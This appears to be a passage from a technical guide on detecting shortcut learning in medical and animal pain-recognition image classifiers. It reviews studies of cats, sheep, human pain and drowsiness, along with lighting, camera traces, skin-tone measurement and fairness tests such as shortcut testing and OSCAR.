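*Explainable automated pain recognition in cats* (Feighelstein, Henze and colleagues, 2023) used one image from each of 84 cats at a veterinary hospital. Veterinarians scored the cats on the Glasgow composite pain scale, which covers behaviour as well as the face. The 42 cats in the pain group scored at least 5 and had a medical reason to be in pain, most often a broken bone. The other 42 scored below 4 and had no known reason to be in pain. Many of them were ill, with conditions such as anaemia or vomiting, so a classifier could not tell the groups apart just by recognising sick cats.

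The researchers compared a 50-layer network that received the pixels with models that received only the coordinates of 48 facial landmarks, points that a person had marked by hand around the ears, eyes, nose and mouth. The best landmark model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Over ten rounds of testing, with no cat in both the training and test sets, they got about 65% accuracy from pixels and 77% from landmarks.

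A model that receives only landmark coordinates can't use brightness, colour or background, but it can still use the angle of the head or the face shape of a breed. Placing the landmarks also takes a lot of work, and annotators can introduce errors, although here they did not know the cat's condition.

The pixel model could have used far more shortcuts than the landmark model, but it was less accurate. This is mildly reassuring about the dataset, because an obvious difference between the two groups' cages or lighting would probably have pushed the pixel model's accuracy well above 65%. The researchers attribute its lower accuracy to the small number of images. In their earlier study of a single breed, with 464 images, both methods reached about 72%. The 12-point gap is also uncertain. With 84 cats, the usual 95% intervals run from about 55% to 75% for the pixel model and from 69% to 86% for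 the landmark model, and both accuracies are the best from several set-ups.

The researchers tested which parts of the face mattered by hiding one region at a time, then showing only one region at a time, and training a new model for each version. As with the background-only networks, the scores measure how much information about pain a region contains, not whether the original model used it.

| Version | Pixel model | Landmark model |
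|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 63.6% | 77.2% |
| Ears hidden | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Eyes hidden | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| Mouth hidden | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| Ears only | 60.8% | 41.2% |
| Eyes only | 52.5% | 70.1% |
| Mouth only | 61.1% | 71.7% |

For the pixel model, they aligned the images so that the eyes were in the same place, then used the same mask for each region in every image, because a mask fitted to each image can itself give a clue. But each mask was a band across the picture. The ear band ran from the top edge down to the top of the eyes, so it also hid or revealed any background at that height.

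This is one of the few pain studies in which researchers quantified their heat maps. They averaged the Grad-CAM heat at each landmark over the images, then averaged the landmarks within each region. With the ears set to 1.00, the eyes had 3.48 and the mouth, including the nose, had 3.97. These figures compare only parts of the face and don't measure how much heat fell on the cage, which had no landmarks.

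Feighelstein and colleagues conclude that the mouth mattered most and the ears least, and stress that this was consistent across methods. The figures support them for the landmark model, but the agreement is weaker for the pixel model. There, the eyes had more than three times as much heat as the ears, but a network given only the eyes scored 52.5%, close to guessing, while one given only the ears scored 60.8%. With 84 cats, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

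The researchers also doubt that the ears are uninformative, because in earlier work on the Feline Grimace Scale, people scored the ears more consistently than the eyes. They think it more likely that the mix of breeds made the ears too varied in size and shape for the models to use, though they say the camera angle or lighting could have had the same effect. The low weight of the ears may therefore reflect how people photographed these cats rather than how cats show pain. Separating these explanations would require repeating the measurements within one breed and at a fixed angle and brightness.

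### Shoulder pain and heat pain in people

Many studies of human pain use the UNBC-McMaster videos, in which 25 patients with shoulder pain move their arms. The labels come from a formula that adds up the strength of certain facial movements:

pain score = brow lowering + tightening around the eyes + nose wrinkling or lip raising + eye closure

The middle two terms each use the stronger of two related movements. The first three terms range from 0 to 5, and eye closure is 0 or 1, so the maximum score is 16.

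Fiorentini and colleagues trained vision transformers on 48,398 frames from these videos and counted any score above 0 as pain. By this rule, closed eyes alone are enough for a "pain" label. They tested the models on patients who were not in the training set. The two best models both had an F1 score of 0.55, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because 82.7% of the frames had a score of 0.

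The model received four successive frames at once, and the researchers published its attention maps for one sample, which it had classified correctly. Each of the last layer's heads, which calculate attention in parallel, produced its own map. One partly overlapped with the closed eyes, another with the lowered brow and a third with the tightened area around the eyes, while a fourth covered most of the face. The researchers took this as evidence that the model detects pain from the relevant facial movements, but they did not measure the overlap, and one sample can't show what the model does on the others. They had also rebuilt every image from a 3D model of the face turned towards the camera, which should have removed most of the background and made it almost inevitable that the maps would fall on the face.

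Prajod, Huber and André learned more from their maps by comparing two models in *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection*. They trained one on the shoulder videos and the other on BioVid, a set of videos of volunteers exposed to painful heat. Both models started from the same 16-layer network, already trained to recognise emotions. The shoulder labels came from the formula above, and the heat labels from the temperature. The test sets contained four new patients and 15 new volunteers.

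For each model, the next table gives the average of its accuracy on pain images and its accuracy on no-pain images. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on shoulder pain | Tested on heat pain |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder pain | 80% | 59% |
| Heat pain | 71% | 70% |

The shoulder model looked better until the researchers tested it on the other dataset, where it still recognised 90% of the pain images but also classified 72% of the no-pain images as pain.

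To find out why, they made relevance maps of the same pictures for both models and subtracted one map from the other. Looking at the results, they saw that the shoulder model's maps put more relevance on the eyes, especially closed eyes, and the heat model's put more on the mouth, especially visible teeth. To test these impressions, they marked which pictures showed closed eyes or visible teeth and trained linear classifiers to detect each sign from each model's internal features. Closed eyes were slightly easier to detect from the shoulder model's features (an F1 score of 81.6 against 78.4), and visible teeth were easier to detect from the heat model's (82.5 against 73.5). Both differences recurred when they retrained the models four more times.

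The differences match how people behaved in the two sets of videos. The shoulder patients usually closed their eyes when they were in pain, but some of the heat volunteers also closed theirs without being in pain. About 90% of the pictures with visible teeth came from the heat videos. Closed eyes appear in the same place on the face in both datasets, but they are a target feature in the shoulder videos and an unreliable cue in the heat videos. Maps of the shoulder model could not have revealed this without the heat dataset.

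Prajod and colleagues suggest that closed eyes could explain the shoulder model's false alarms, but this is at best a partial explanation. Only about 20% of the no-pain heat images showed closed eyes, so even if the model got all of those wrong, most of its errors on no-pain images would have another cause. The linear classifiers also show only that a sign can be detected from the model's features, not that the model uses it to decide. A more direct test would compare the model's false alarm rates on no-pain faces with open eyes and those with closed eyes.

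### Drowsiness from the face and from the eyes

Cropping closely around the eyes is a common idea in drowsiness detection. Kao and Chan (2022), in *Comparison of Eye and Face Features on Drowsiness Analysis*, tested it on videos that 60 people had made with their own phones or webcams. They used one alert and one drowsy video from each person, labelled by self-ratings on a sleepiness scale. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on the whole face, only the eyes, or both, and repeated a 7-to-3 split between training and test data four times. The best AUC of the four rounds was 0.814 for the face, 0.897 for the eyes and 0.935 for both.

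The researchers also made Grad-CAM maps and judged the ones for the eye images more reasonable. They concluded that a whole face distracts the network. They criticised earlier whole-face studies because none had checked whether the network had learned to recognise drowsiness or only faces.

If frames from the same video were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could get the label right by recognising the video, and a map centred on the face would not reveal this. Recognising the person would not be enough, because every person here appears with both labels.

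The comparison of eyes and faces is also weak because the eyes were shown at different resolutions. Kao and Chan shrank the whole face to 28 × 28 pixels but resized each eye to 16 × 64. If an eye is about a fifth as wide as the face, it would be only five or six pixels wide in the face image. The eye network may have done better because the eyelids were visible in its images, not because the rest of the face was distracting. The higher score for both images together fits this explanation, since adding the face helped once the eyes were large enough. To test for distraction, they would have needed to keep the eyes at the same resolution and hide the rest of the face.

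### Sheep and named facial signs

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (September 2026), Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán tried to build the explanation into the classifier. They used 484 images of sheep in which people had labelled the ears, eyes and nose on a pain scale from 0 to 2. The label for the whole image is the highest level in any region, which gave 334 images with no pain, 126 with moderate pain and 24 with severe pain.

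Their first model used attention to compare each part of the face with written descriptions of the signs. Its attention maps were neatly organised by region, and it could produce fluent sentences about which signs it had found. But when the researchers removed one description at a time, the model's score for its chosen label, typically between 1 and 10, changed by about 0.0001. The maps looked orderly because the researchers had allowed each region to attend only to its own four descriptions. Within each region, the model gave all four nearly equal weight, whatever the picture showed.

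They replaced it with a concept bottleneck, a model that must first predict named signs and can then use only those predictions to choose the label. It works in four steps:

1. Cut out the ears, eyes and nose, using boxes supplied with the images.
2. Give each region a score for each of its possible signs, such as "eye open" or "eye partly closed", so that the scores for one region add up to 1.
3. Keep the highest score for each of the eight signs, which leaves eight numbers for the image.
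4. Multiply each number by a weight for each pain level, add up the results, and choose the level with the highest total.

In an invented example, a score of 0.8 for a partly closed eye and a weight of 0.5 for moderate pain would add 0.4 to the total for moderate pain. A person can therefore see exactly how much each named sign contributed. During training, the researchers penalised the model for getting signs wrong as well as pain levels.

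The bottleneck was right on 80.4% of images, averaged over five rounds, while always answering "no pain" would have scored 69%. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the bottleneck scored 0.524, compared with 0.609 for an ordinary network that gave no explanation. The researchers gave each round a similar mix of pain levels but do not mention keeping images of the same sheep together, so subject leakage may have inflated the models' scores. There were also too few images of severe pain for any of the models to learn it reliably.

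Because people had labelled the signs, the researchers could check whether the named scores meant what they said.

| Sign | Share of labels for that region | Share the model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ear rotated | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye partly closed | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose in a shallow U (relaxed) | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose in a shallow V | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose in an extended V | 0.3% | 0% |

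The model had learned to recognise some signs in the ears and eyes. For instance, it identified rotated ears far more often than it would have by guessing in proportion to how common they were. The overall accuracy for signs would not have shown this, because at 80.1% it was lower than the 86.9% the model would have scored by always naming the most common sign for each region.

An extended V is the most severe nose sign on the scale, and it appeared only once among the 1,941 labelled regions. Yet in 12 test images that the researchers examined, the model identified six of the 11 noses as an extended V. All six were relaxed, and the model classified the images containing them as showing no pain. The model also gave an extended V more weight towards "no pain" than it gave any other sign, although under the labelling rule an extended V always means severe pain.

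The training data had only one real example of an extended V, so the network had little from which to learn what the sign looks like. It could use the score for this sign to record some other cue that was common in sheep without pain, and the final step then gave the score a suitable weight. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán call this concept leakage. They did not identify the cue, which may not have been on the nose, because the network combined information from all the regions before it scored the signs. When they removed this mixing, the accuracy for signs rose from 80.1% to 91.1%, but kappa for pain fell from 0.524 to 0.446. Some of the model's success had therefore depended on scores that included information from outside the regions they were named after.

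### What named signs add to a map

An attention map of the sheep classifier would probably have marked the nose, which could have reassured a developer because the nose is on the pain scale. The bottleneck instead stated specifically that the nose is in an extended V, so the sheep is not in pain. Anyone who knows the scale can see that this reasoning is wrong, and the picture shows that the nose is relaxed. The final step also receives only the named scores, so they must have influenced the answer.

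Naming a classifier's numbers after clinical signs does not guarantee that they measure those signs. When the researchers stopped penalising wrong signs during training, kappa for pain stayed about the same, at 0.528, but the accuracy for signs fell to 10.9%. The classifier still based every answer on eight numbers with clinical names, but those names were now nearly always wrong. A developer who checked only how well the classifier judged pain would not have noticed.

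A model can also use a shortcut to detect a sign that it usually gets right. Suppose a laboratory dims the lights in its recovery room, where most of the animals with partly closed eyes are. The network could learn to output "eye partly closed" whenever the picture is dark. Its explanation would agree with the grimace scale, and it would usually be correct on pictures from that laboratory. To catch this, the developer would need to check the accuracy for each sign separately in dim and bright pictures, and test whether the eyelid score changes when only the lighting does.

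## Testing for lighting, camera and skin colour

Replacing the background doesn't remove shortcuts based on lighting, camera or skin colour. Dim light darkens the face as well as the wall, a camera leaves traces in every part of the image, and skin colour is on the face. A classifier that relies on any of these can therefore pass a background-swap test. Attention maps are also little help, because brightness has no particular location and skin colour appears in the same place as the expression. To test for these cues, the developer has to change them directly or compare the classifier's errors across groups of images.

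### Drawing response curves

A response curve shows how the pain score changes as the developer alters one property of the image in steps. The developer takes test images of animals that were not in the training set, makes a version of each image at every step, and plots the average score against the property's value. Images of animals in pain and images of animals not in pain need separate lines.

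| Property | How to vary it | Range to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Multiply all pixel values by the same factor | From the darkest to the brightest room in the records |
| Colour temperature | Raise red and lower blue for a warmer light, or the reverse for a cooler one | The lamps and daylight in the records |
| Blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours over a growing distance | From the sharpest to the most blurred images in use |
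| Compression | Save the image as a JPEG, a file format that discards fine detail, at falling quality | The settings of all the cameras in use |

Much larger changes would make the image unlike anything in the training set, which is also the drawback of blacking out a face.

The shape of the two lines matters more than how far either moves. In this invented example, each number is the average predicted probability of pain.

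| Version | Images with pain | Images without pain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 40% darker | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 40% brighter | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Slight blur | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Heavy blur | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Darkening the images raises the score whether or not the animal is in pain, and brightening them lowers it, as we would expect if the classifier used darkness as evidence of pain. Blur moves the two lines closer together, from 0.50 apart to 0.13, because it obscures the eyelids. This weakness is a reason to reject blurred images, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut.

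A brightness curve like this one can arise without a shortcut. Darkening a picture may hide the edge of an open eye and make it look half closed, which would also raise both lines. The developer should check whether the pain images in the training set were darker than the others. If they were, the developer should train a copy of the classifier on images whose lighting is unrelated to the label, then draw the same curve for the copy. A much flatter curve would mean that the original had learned to associate darkness with pain from its training data.

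A very confident classifier can look insensitive to light on the plot, because a probability of 0.98 has almost no room to rise. Plotting the raw score that the network converts to a probability avoids this. Averages can also hide changes when the scores of different animals move in opposite directions, so the developer should plot a line for each animal and report how many of the classifier's answers change.

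Darkening a picture with software also doesn't reproduce the shadows and sensor noise of a photograph taken in a dim room. To confirm the result with real photographs, staff can photograph the same calm animal under several lamp settings within a few minutes. The animal's pain is unlikely to change in that time, so if the score consistently changes with the lamp setting, the classifier is probably responding to the light.

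### Traces that a camera leaves

Some camera cues are visible to the eye. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that dermatoscopes, the magnifying cameras that doctors use on skin, darken the corners of the picture. The shape of this dark border differs between devices, so it can reveal which clinic took the image.

Other traces are too faint for people to notice. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies them in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. It covers traces of how an image was processed, such as compression and resizing, and of how it was taken, such as the camera's maker and lens aperture.

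They measured whether a simple classifier could work out these details from the encoder's features alone, and whether the details affected what the encoder recognised, which they call distraction. To measure distraction for compression, they labelled each test image by finding the most similar images in a labelled collection. In one round, the images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all the others had a different one. In the other round, they reversed this.

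distraction = |accuracy when the correct class shares the compression − accuracy when the wrong classes share it|

A distraction of zero would mean that compression made no difference to accuracy.

In the main experiment, researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They then trained 50-layer networks on versions of ImageNet in which a growing share of images used their class's setting and the rest used random settings. The stronger this link between class and setting, the more distraction they measured. A weak link did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, but a strong one did. On test images compressed in the same way as the training images, accuracy rose instead. A developer who tested only on images from the same source would therefore have preferred the networks that relied most on compression.

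When the researchers strongly linked only compression to the classes, the networks also became better at detecting resizing, the camera's maker and the aperture. Training against one such cue also reduced sensitivity to the others. The networks seem to have learned to use faint pixel patterns in general.

Similar links exist in ordinary collections. Photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues built three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which the link between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual, typical, or stronger than usual. The links measured 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link were the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising what was in the picture.

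They also tried two ways to reduce the problem in a network trained on the original ImageNet images. The first added random distortions during training, and the most effective combination was blur, colour changes and conversion to grey. The second added a layer to the finished network and trained it to hide the compression setting.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra distortions | Added layer | Both |
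|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression identified from the features | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Camera maker identified from the features | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by compression, in points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by type of camera, in points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Objects recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Random guessing among the six compression settings would be right about 17% of the time, so even the combined remedy left some trace of the setting in the features.

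None of these networks judged pain, and the distraction in the ordinary network was only a few points. But the natural link between compression and class in ImageNet was very weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.047. For two yes-or-no records, Cramér's V is the absolute value of phi, and the invented laboratory's lighting had a phi of 0.61. A laboratory that used one camera for nearly all its pain images and another for the rest would have an even stronger link. Many pain classifiers also start from a network trained on ImageNet, as Andresen and colleagues' mouse classifier did, so they may be able to detect these traces before they are trained on pain images.

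To test for this, the developer can re-save the pain images with the size and compression typical of the no-pain images, and vice versa, then count how many answers change. Saving every image in the same format is sensible, but it doesn't remove the traces of earlier processing. After Drenkow and colleagues resized all the skin images, their network could still detect the original dimensions.

Generated images also carry processing traces. When Stojnić and colleagues trained networks only on synthetic pictures, all saved with the same compression, the networks still picked up processing cues, which interfered with their predictions about as much as in networks trained on photographs. A developer who tests a pain classifier on generated faces therefore can't assume that the pictures differ only in visible ways.

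### Measuring skin colour

To compare a classifier's errors across skin tones, the developer first needs to measure skin tone. The individual typology angle does this from the colour of the pixels:

angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is positive for yellow and negative for blue. The angle is larger for lighter skin and negative for skin with a lightness below 50.

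Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch of skin has an L* of 65 and a b* of 15. The angle is arctan((65 − 50)/15), or 45 degrees. If someone dims the lamp and L* falls to 58, the angle falls to arctan(8/15), or about 28 degrees. A yellower lamp that raises b* to 25 and leaves L* at 65 would lower the angle to about 31 degrees. If the boundary between two skin-tone classes were at 40 degrees, either change in lighting would move this person into the darker class.

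This is a particular problem for pain images. If staff photograph patients in dimmer light when they are in pain, the same people will seem to have darker skin in the pain images than in the others. The developer would then find a link between skin tone and pain that came entirely from the lighting. It is safer to measure each person's skin tone once, under a standard light with a colour card in view, and use that value for all of their images. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) lists lighting, camera quality, pose and facial expression among the things that can alter an automated reading, so the reference picture should show a neutral face.

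The Fitzpatrick scale is older and more common in medicine, and has six levels. Attia and Mukherjee describe type I skin as very pale skin that burns in the sun and never tans, and type VI as dark brown or black skin that does not burn. Because the scale is partly based on how skin reacts to the sun, a rater who sees only a photograph has to guess that reaction. *Colorimetric skin tone scale* also warns that the race a rater perceives can bias the rating.

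Measuring the angle is not clearly more accurate than human rating. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that human raters disagreed somewhat, and that an automated rating based on the angle agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. The automated rating is faster, cheaper and more consistent, but it is still wrong when the face is badly lit.

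Both scales mainly run from light to dark. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) also measured skin hue, from red to yellow, and found biases in datasets and models that a light-to-dark scale alone does not reveal. For furred animals, the nearest equivalent is coat colour, which the developer can usually take from the breed or strain record.

### What a gap in error rates can prove

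With skin tone recorded, the developer can calculate two error rates for each skin-tone group. The miss rate is the share of pain images that the classifier labels "no pain", and the false alarm rate is the share of no-pain images that it labels "pain". Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

A gap between groups shows that the classifier works less well for some people, but it doesn't show why. The classifier may use skin colour as a shortcut. It may also have seen too few examples from one group, or learned from labels that were less accurate for that group. The condition may look different on different skin, or one group's images may be of poorer quality.

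Comparing the miss rate and the false alarm rate can suggest which explanation to check first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both rates are 10% for lighter faces. If darker faces have a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 4%, the classifier is biased towards "no pain" for them, as we would expect if it had learned to associate dark skin with comfort. If both rates are about 22% for darker faces, the classifier is worse at reading them, which fits a lack of examples or poor images better. Neither pattern proves the cause, since a bias towards "no pain" could also come from training labels by raters who underestimated pain in one group.

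Equal error rates don't show that the classifier ignores skin colour. Suppose it slightly lowers the score of every darker face, but the darker-skinned patients in the test set are in more severe pain, which raises their scores by about the same amount. The miss rates for the two groups would match, but at another hospital where pain was equally severe in both groups, the classifier would miss more pain in darker faces.

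Biased labels can also make the rates look equal. In *From Deception to Perception*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used an image generator to change the apparent skin tone, age, or both in 100 pictures of Black and white people with painful expressions. Workers on an American and a Chinese online platform scored the facial movements in each picture, and the researchers calculated a pain score with the 0-to-16 formula used for the shoulder-pain videos. The average score on the American platform was 11.9 for light skin and 10.8 for dark skin. On the Chinese platform, the averages were 10.6 for light skin and 9.6 for dark skin.

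Facial landmark positions did not differ significantly between versions, so the gap probably came from how the raters saw the faces. The editing also changed some hairstyles, which may have contributed to it. A classifier trained on such labels could match them perfectly in both groups and still underestimate pain in people with darker skin.

### Men and women in the shoulder-pain videos

A study of gender shows how much the choice of error rate matters. For *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the UNBC-McMaster videos of 13 women and 12 men with shoulder pain. Two were support-vector machines, older programs that separate the labels with a boundary, one flat and the other curved. The other two models were a 50-layer network and a vision transformer. These rates come from the researchers' published counts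 of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Missed pain, men | Missed pain, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 17.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Curved boundary | 18.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 50-layer network | 14.5% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

All four models missed pain about twice as often in men as in women, and gave more false alarms for women. Overall accuracy did not show these differences because most of the images showed no pain, so the misses had little effect on it. The model with the curved boundary had the smallest gap in accuracy between men and women, at 0.3 points, but the largest gap in missed pain, at 9.1 points.

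The models were biased towards predicting pain for women, probably because of the training data. Pain was much rarer than no pain, so Green and colleagues created extra pain images by blending existing ones from the same person. The women had more pain images to begin with, so they also gained more. Going by the published counts, about 59% of the women's training images then showed pain, compared with 38% of the men's. Labelling every woman as in pain and every man as not in pain would have been right for about 60% of the training images.

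The researchers put images of all 25 people in both the training and test sets, so the models could also have learned how often each person was in pain. This probably inflated the accuracies, which ranged from 95% to 98%, and the error rates were measured only on people the models had already seen. There were 12 men, so one or two whose expressions were hard to read could also account for much of the gap. The number of people in each group limits any comparison of this kind.

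The study shows that these models treated men and women in this dataset differently. It can't show whether the models used gender, individual identity or the look of particular videos, and its result may not hold for new patients.

### Changing only the skin tone of a face

A more direct test is to edit the skin tone, keep the expression the same, and see whether the pain score changes. For this test, Liu and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on 360 of their original and edited pictures, using the online workers' scores as labels, and tested it on the other 40. Each test face appeared in both skin tones.

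The predictions for the two skin tones differed by 1.29% on average. When the researchers gave both versions of each training face the average of their two labels, the difference fell by about a quarter, to 0.97%. (They report 33% because they divided by the smaller number.) In a third version, they gave the network each person's race, gender and age as extra inputs. Its squared error, measured against one doctor's scores, fell from 13.0 to 7.9, but the difference between skin tones rose to 13.4%. Combining the extra inputs with the averaged labels gave almost the same error, 7.8, but a difference of only 3.1%. Judged by error alone, the last two networks would therefore look almost equally good, although skin tone affected one's predictions more than four times as much as the other's.

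The 1.29% is hard to interpret because the formula adds up differences in points on the pain scale, while the results are given as percentages. The researchers also converted every picture to grey, so they tested lightness, not colour. Because all the original pictures showed pain, they couldn't test whether the network gave more false alarms for one group.

Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, used generated faces on a much larger scale. They made 10,710 images in pairs of one neutral and one expressive face. The images cover five ethnic groups, two age ranges and both genders. Half of the expressive faces show pain, and the rest show other expressions, such as talking or laughing. They report that existing pain-detection models performed substantially better on some demographic groups than on others when tested on these images.

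Ethnic group is not the same as skin tone. Each generated person also has only one expressive face, so comparing groups means comparing different faces. The generator may have drawn pain more clearly for some groups, in which case a model would do better on those groups without using skin colour. Editing the same face, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

These two studies are limited evidence because neither measured how often a pain classifier misses pain in real colour photographs of people with different skin tones. A developer therefore can't use them to estimate how much the miss rate differs between skin tones, and has to measure the difference for each classifier.

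### Varying how strongly the model encodes an attribute

When the developer finds a gap, the next step is to test whether the classifier's use of skin colour causes it. Finding that the network encodes skin colour, meaning that a simple program can recover it from the network's features, is not enough to show this, because a network often encodes an attribute without using it to choose the label.

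Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checking whether its unfairness also changes (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*). They started with classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) in chest X-rays, using the patient's age as the attribute.

They added a second output that predicted age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. During training, the shared part of the network then followed the sum of two gradients:

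total gradient = gradient for the diagnosis + λ × gradient for age

A positive λ pushes the network to encode age more strongly. A negative λ reverses the second gradient and pushes the network to remove information about age. A λ of zero gives an ordinary classifier. The researchers used 25 values of λ and trained five networks with each, for a total of 125.

For every network, they then measured how much information about age its features contained and how unfair its predictions were. To measure the age information, they froze the network and trained a simple program to estimate age from its features. Estimates from the ordinary effusion classifier's features were off by 11.9 years on average. Always guessing the mean age would have given an average error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly to estimate age was off by 6.4.

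They measured unfairness by fitting curves to the classifier's detection and false alarm rates by age, then averaging the steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether each rose or fell. They call this average separation. A separation of s means that performance changes by a factor of e^(10s) over ten years of age, which is about 10.5% for a separation of 0.01 and 22% for 0.02. The ordinary classifiers scored between 0.01 and 0.02.

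If age is a shortcut, networks that encode less information about age should be fairer. The researchers tested this with a rank correlation between separation and the error in estimating age, where a negative value suggests a shortcut. They repeated the test after removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion, and then applied the test to a skin classifier that recognises acne.

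| Training set | Gap in average age between labels | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

As expected, the test on effusion found a clear shortcut when the researchers had strengthened one, a weak shortcut in the original data, and none once they had balanced the ages. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, those trained on data with the strengthened shortcut had a separation of 0.038, while those trained on balanced ages had only 0.002. How well a network encoded age was therefore a poor predictor of how unfair it was.

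The acne classifier showed three signs of a shortcut: it was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, it encoded age strongly, and acne was closely linked to age in its training data. However, changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that something else probably caused most of the gap, such as acne looking different in older people. If so, training the network to ignore age would be the wrong remedy.

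That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The correlation for acne, −0.18, is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, although only the effusion result met the usual cut-off for significance. The researchers say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its strength.

They also applied the test to race, using classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays of patients who identified as Black or white. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. The sign is positive here because they measured how well race could be predicted, not the error. In this case, reducing the shortcut made some networks fairer than the ordinary classifier without making them less accurate.

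A developer could run the same test on a pain classifier by training the second output to predict skin tone, brightness or camera, and measuring unfairness by the gap in miss rates between groups. The test requires many training runs, a record of the attribute for each image, and enough subjects in each group for the gap to be stable. The last requirement would rule out most of the animal studies described so far.

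### Comparing which regions three models use

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which looks for shortcuts by comparing attention maps from three models. The first is the classifier under test. The second was trained for the same task on data in which an attribute, such as a person's sex, is balanced across the labels. The third predicts that attribute. If the tested classifier relies on the attribute, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps more than the balanced model's maps can explain.

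For a pain classifier and skin tone, the method would work like this:

1. Make an attention map of every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide the images into the same blocks, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the blocks in each map from most to least important.
3. Take each block's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Calculate how closely the rankings of the tested model and the attribute model agree after removing what the balanced model's ranking predicts.

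The result of the last step is a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B stand for the tested, attribute and balanced models, then

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

In an invented example, the tested model's ranking correlates at 0.8 with the attribute model's and 0.5 with the balanced model's, and the attribute and balanced models' rankings correlate at 0.4. The partial correlation between the tested and attribute models, controlling for the balanced model, is (0.8 − 0.2) / √(0.75 × 0.84), or about 0.76. Most of their resemblance remains, so it doesn't come merely from both using the middle of the face.

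Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on classifiers for blond hair in photographs of faces, effusion in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each case, they made the label strongly correlated with sex in the training data. For the photographs and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training images did not fit this pattern.

| Task | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Blond hair | 0.85 to 0.97 |
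| Effusion | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 |

The ranges cover two types of network and several ways of dividing the image. As the researchers raised the share of training images that broke the link, up to 40%, the worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. They suggest that a negative value points to a cue in a definite place, such as the lower part of the face, while a value near zero points to a cue spread across the image.

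The experiment also supports Brown and colleagues' warning about encoding. A simple program could recover sex from the features of the most biased 50-layer hair classifier with an AUC of 0.98, and from those of the balanced one with an AUC of 0.97. A check for encoding alone would not have revealed the large difference in their worst-group accuracies.

OSCAR also scores each block by how much it contributes to the correlation. As a demonstration, the researchers used these scores to weaken features from shortcut regions and strengthen those from task regions, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy for the 50-layer hair classifier rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffling the scores left it at about 21% on average. On the X-rays, the same step raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and lowered the other's from 34.6% to 33.4%. The regions can therefore be useful when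 a cue has a definite location, but they helped little on the X-rays, where the cue had none.

The method works only if faces or bodies are in roughly the same position in every image and the developer has enough varied data to train the balanced model. It also depends on the attention maps, which came from Grad-CAM in most of these experiments. Comparing three models on the same images should cancel out some of the errors the maps share, such as a tendency to mark high-contrast edges, but it can't recover information missing from the maps. Brightness affects every block at once, so a model that relies on it may not produce a distinctive ranking. A low partial correlation would then be poor evidence that a pain classifier doesn't rely on brightness. A response curve tests this better and requires only the finished classifier.

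## Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

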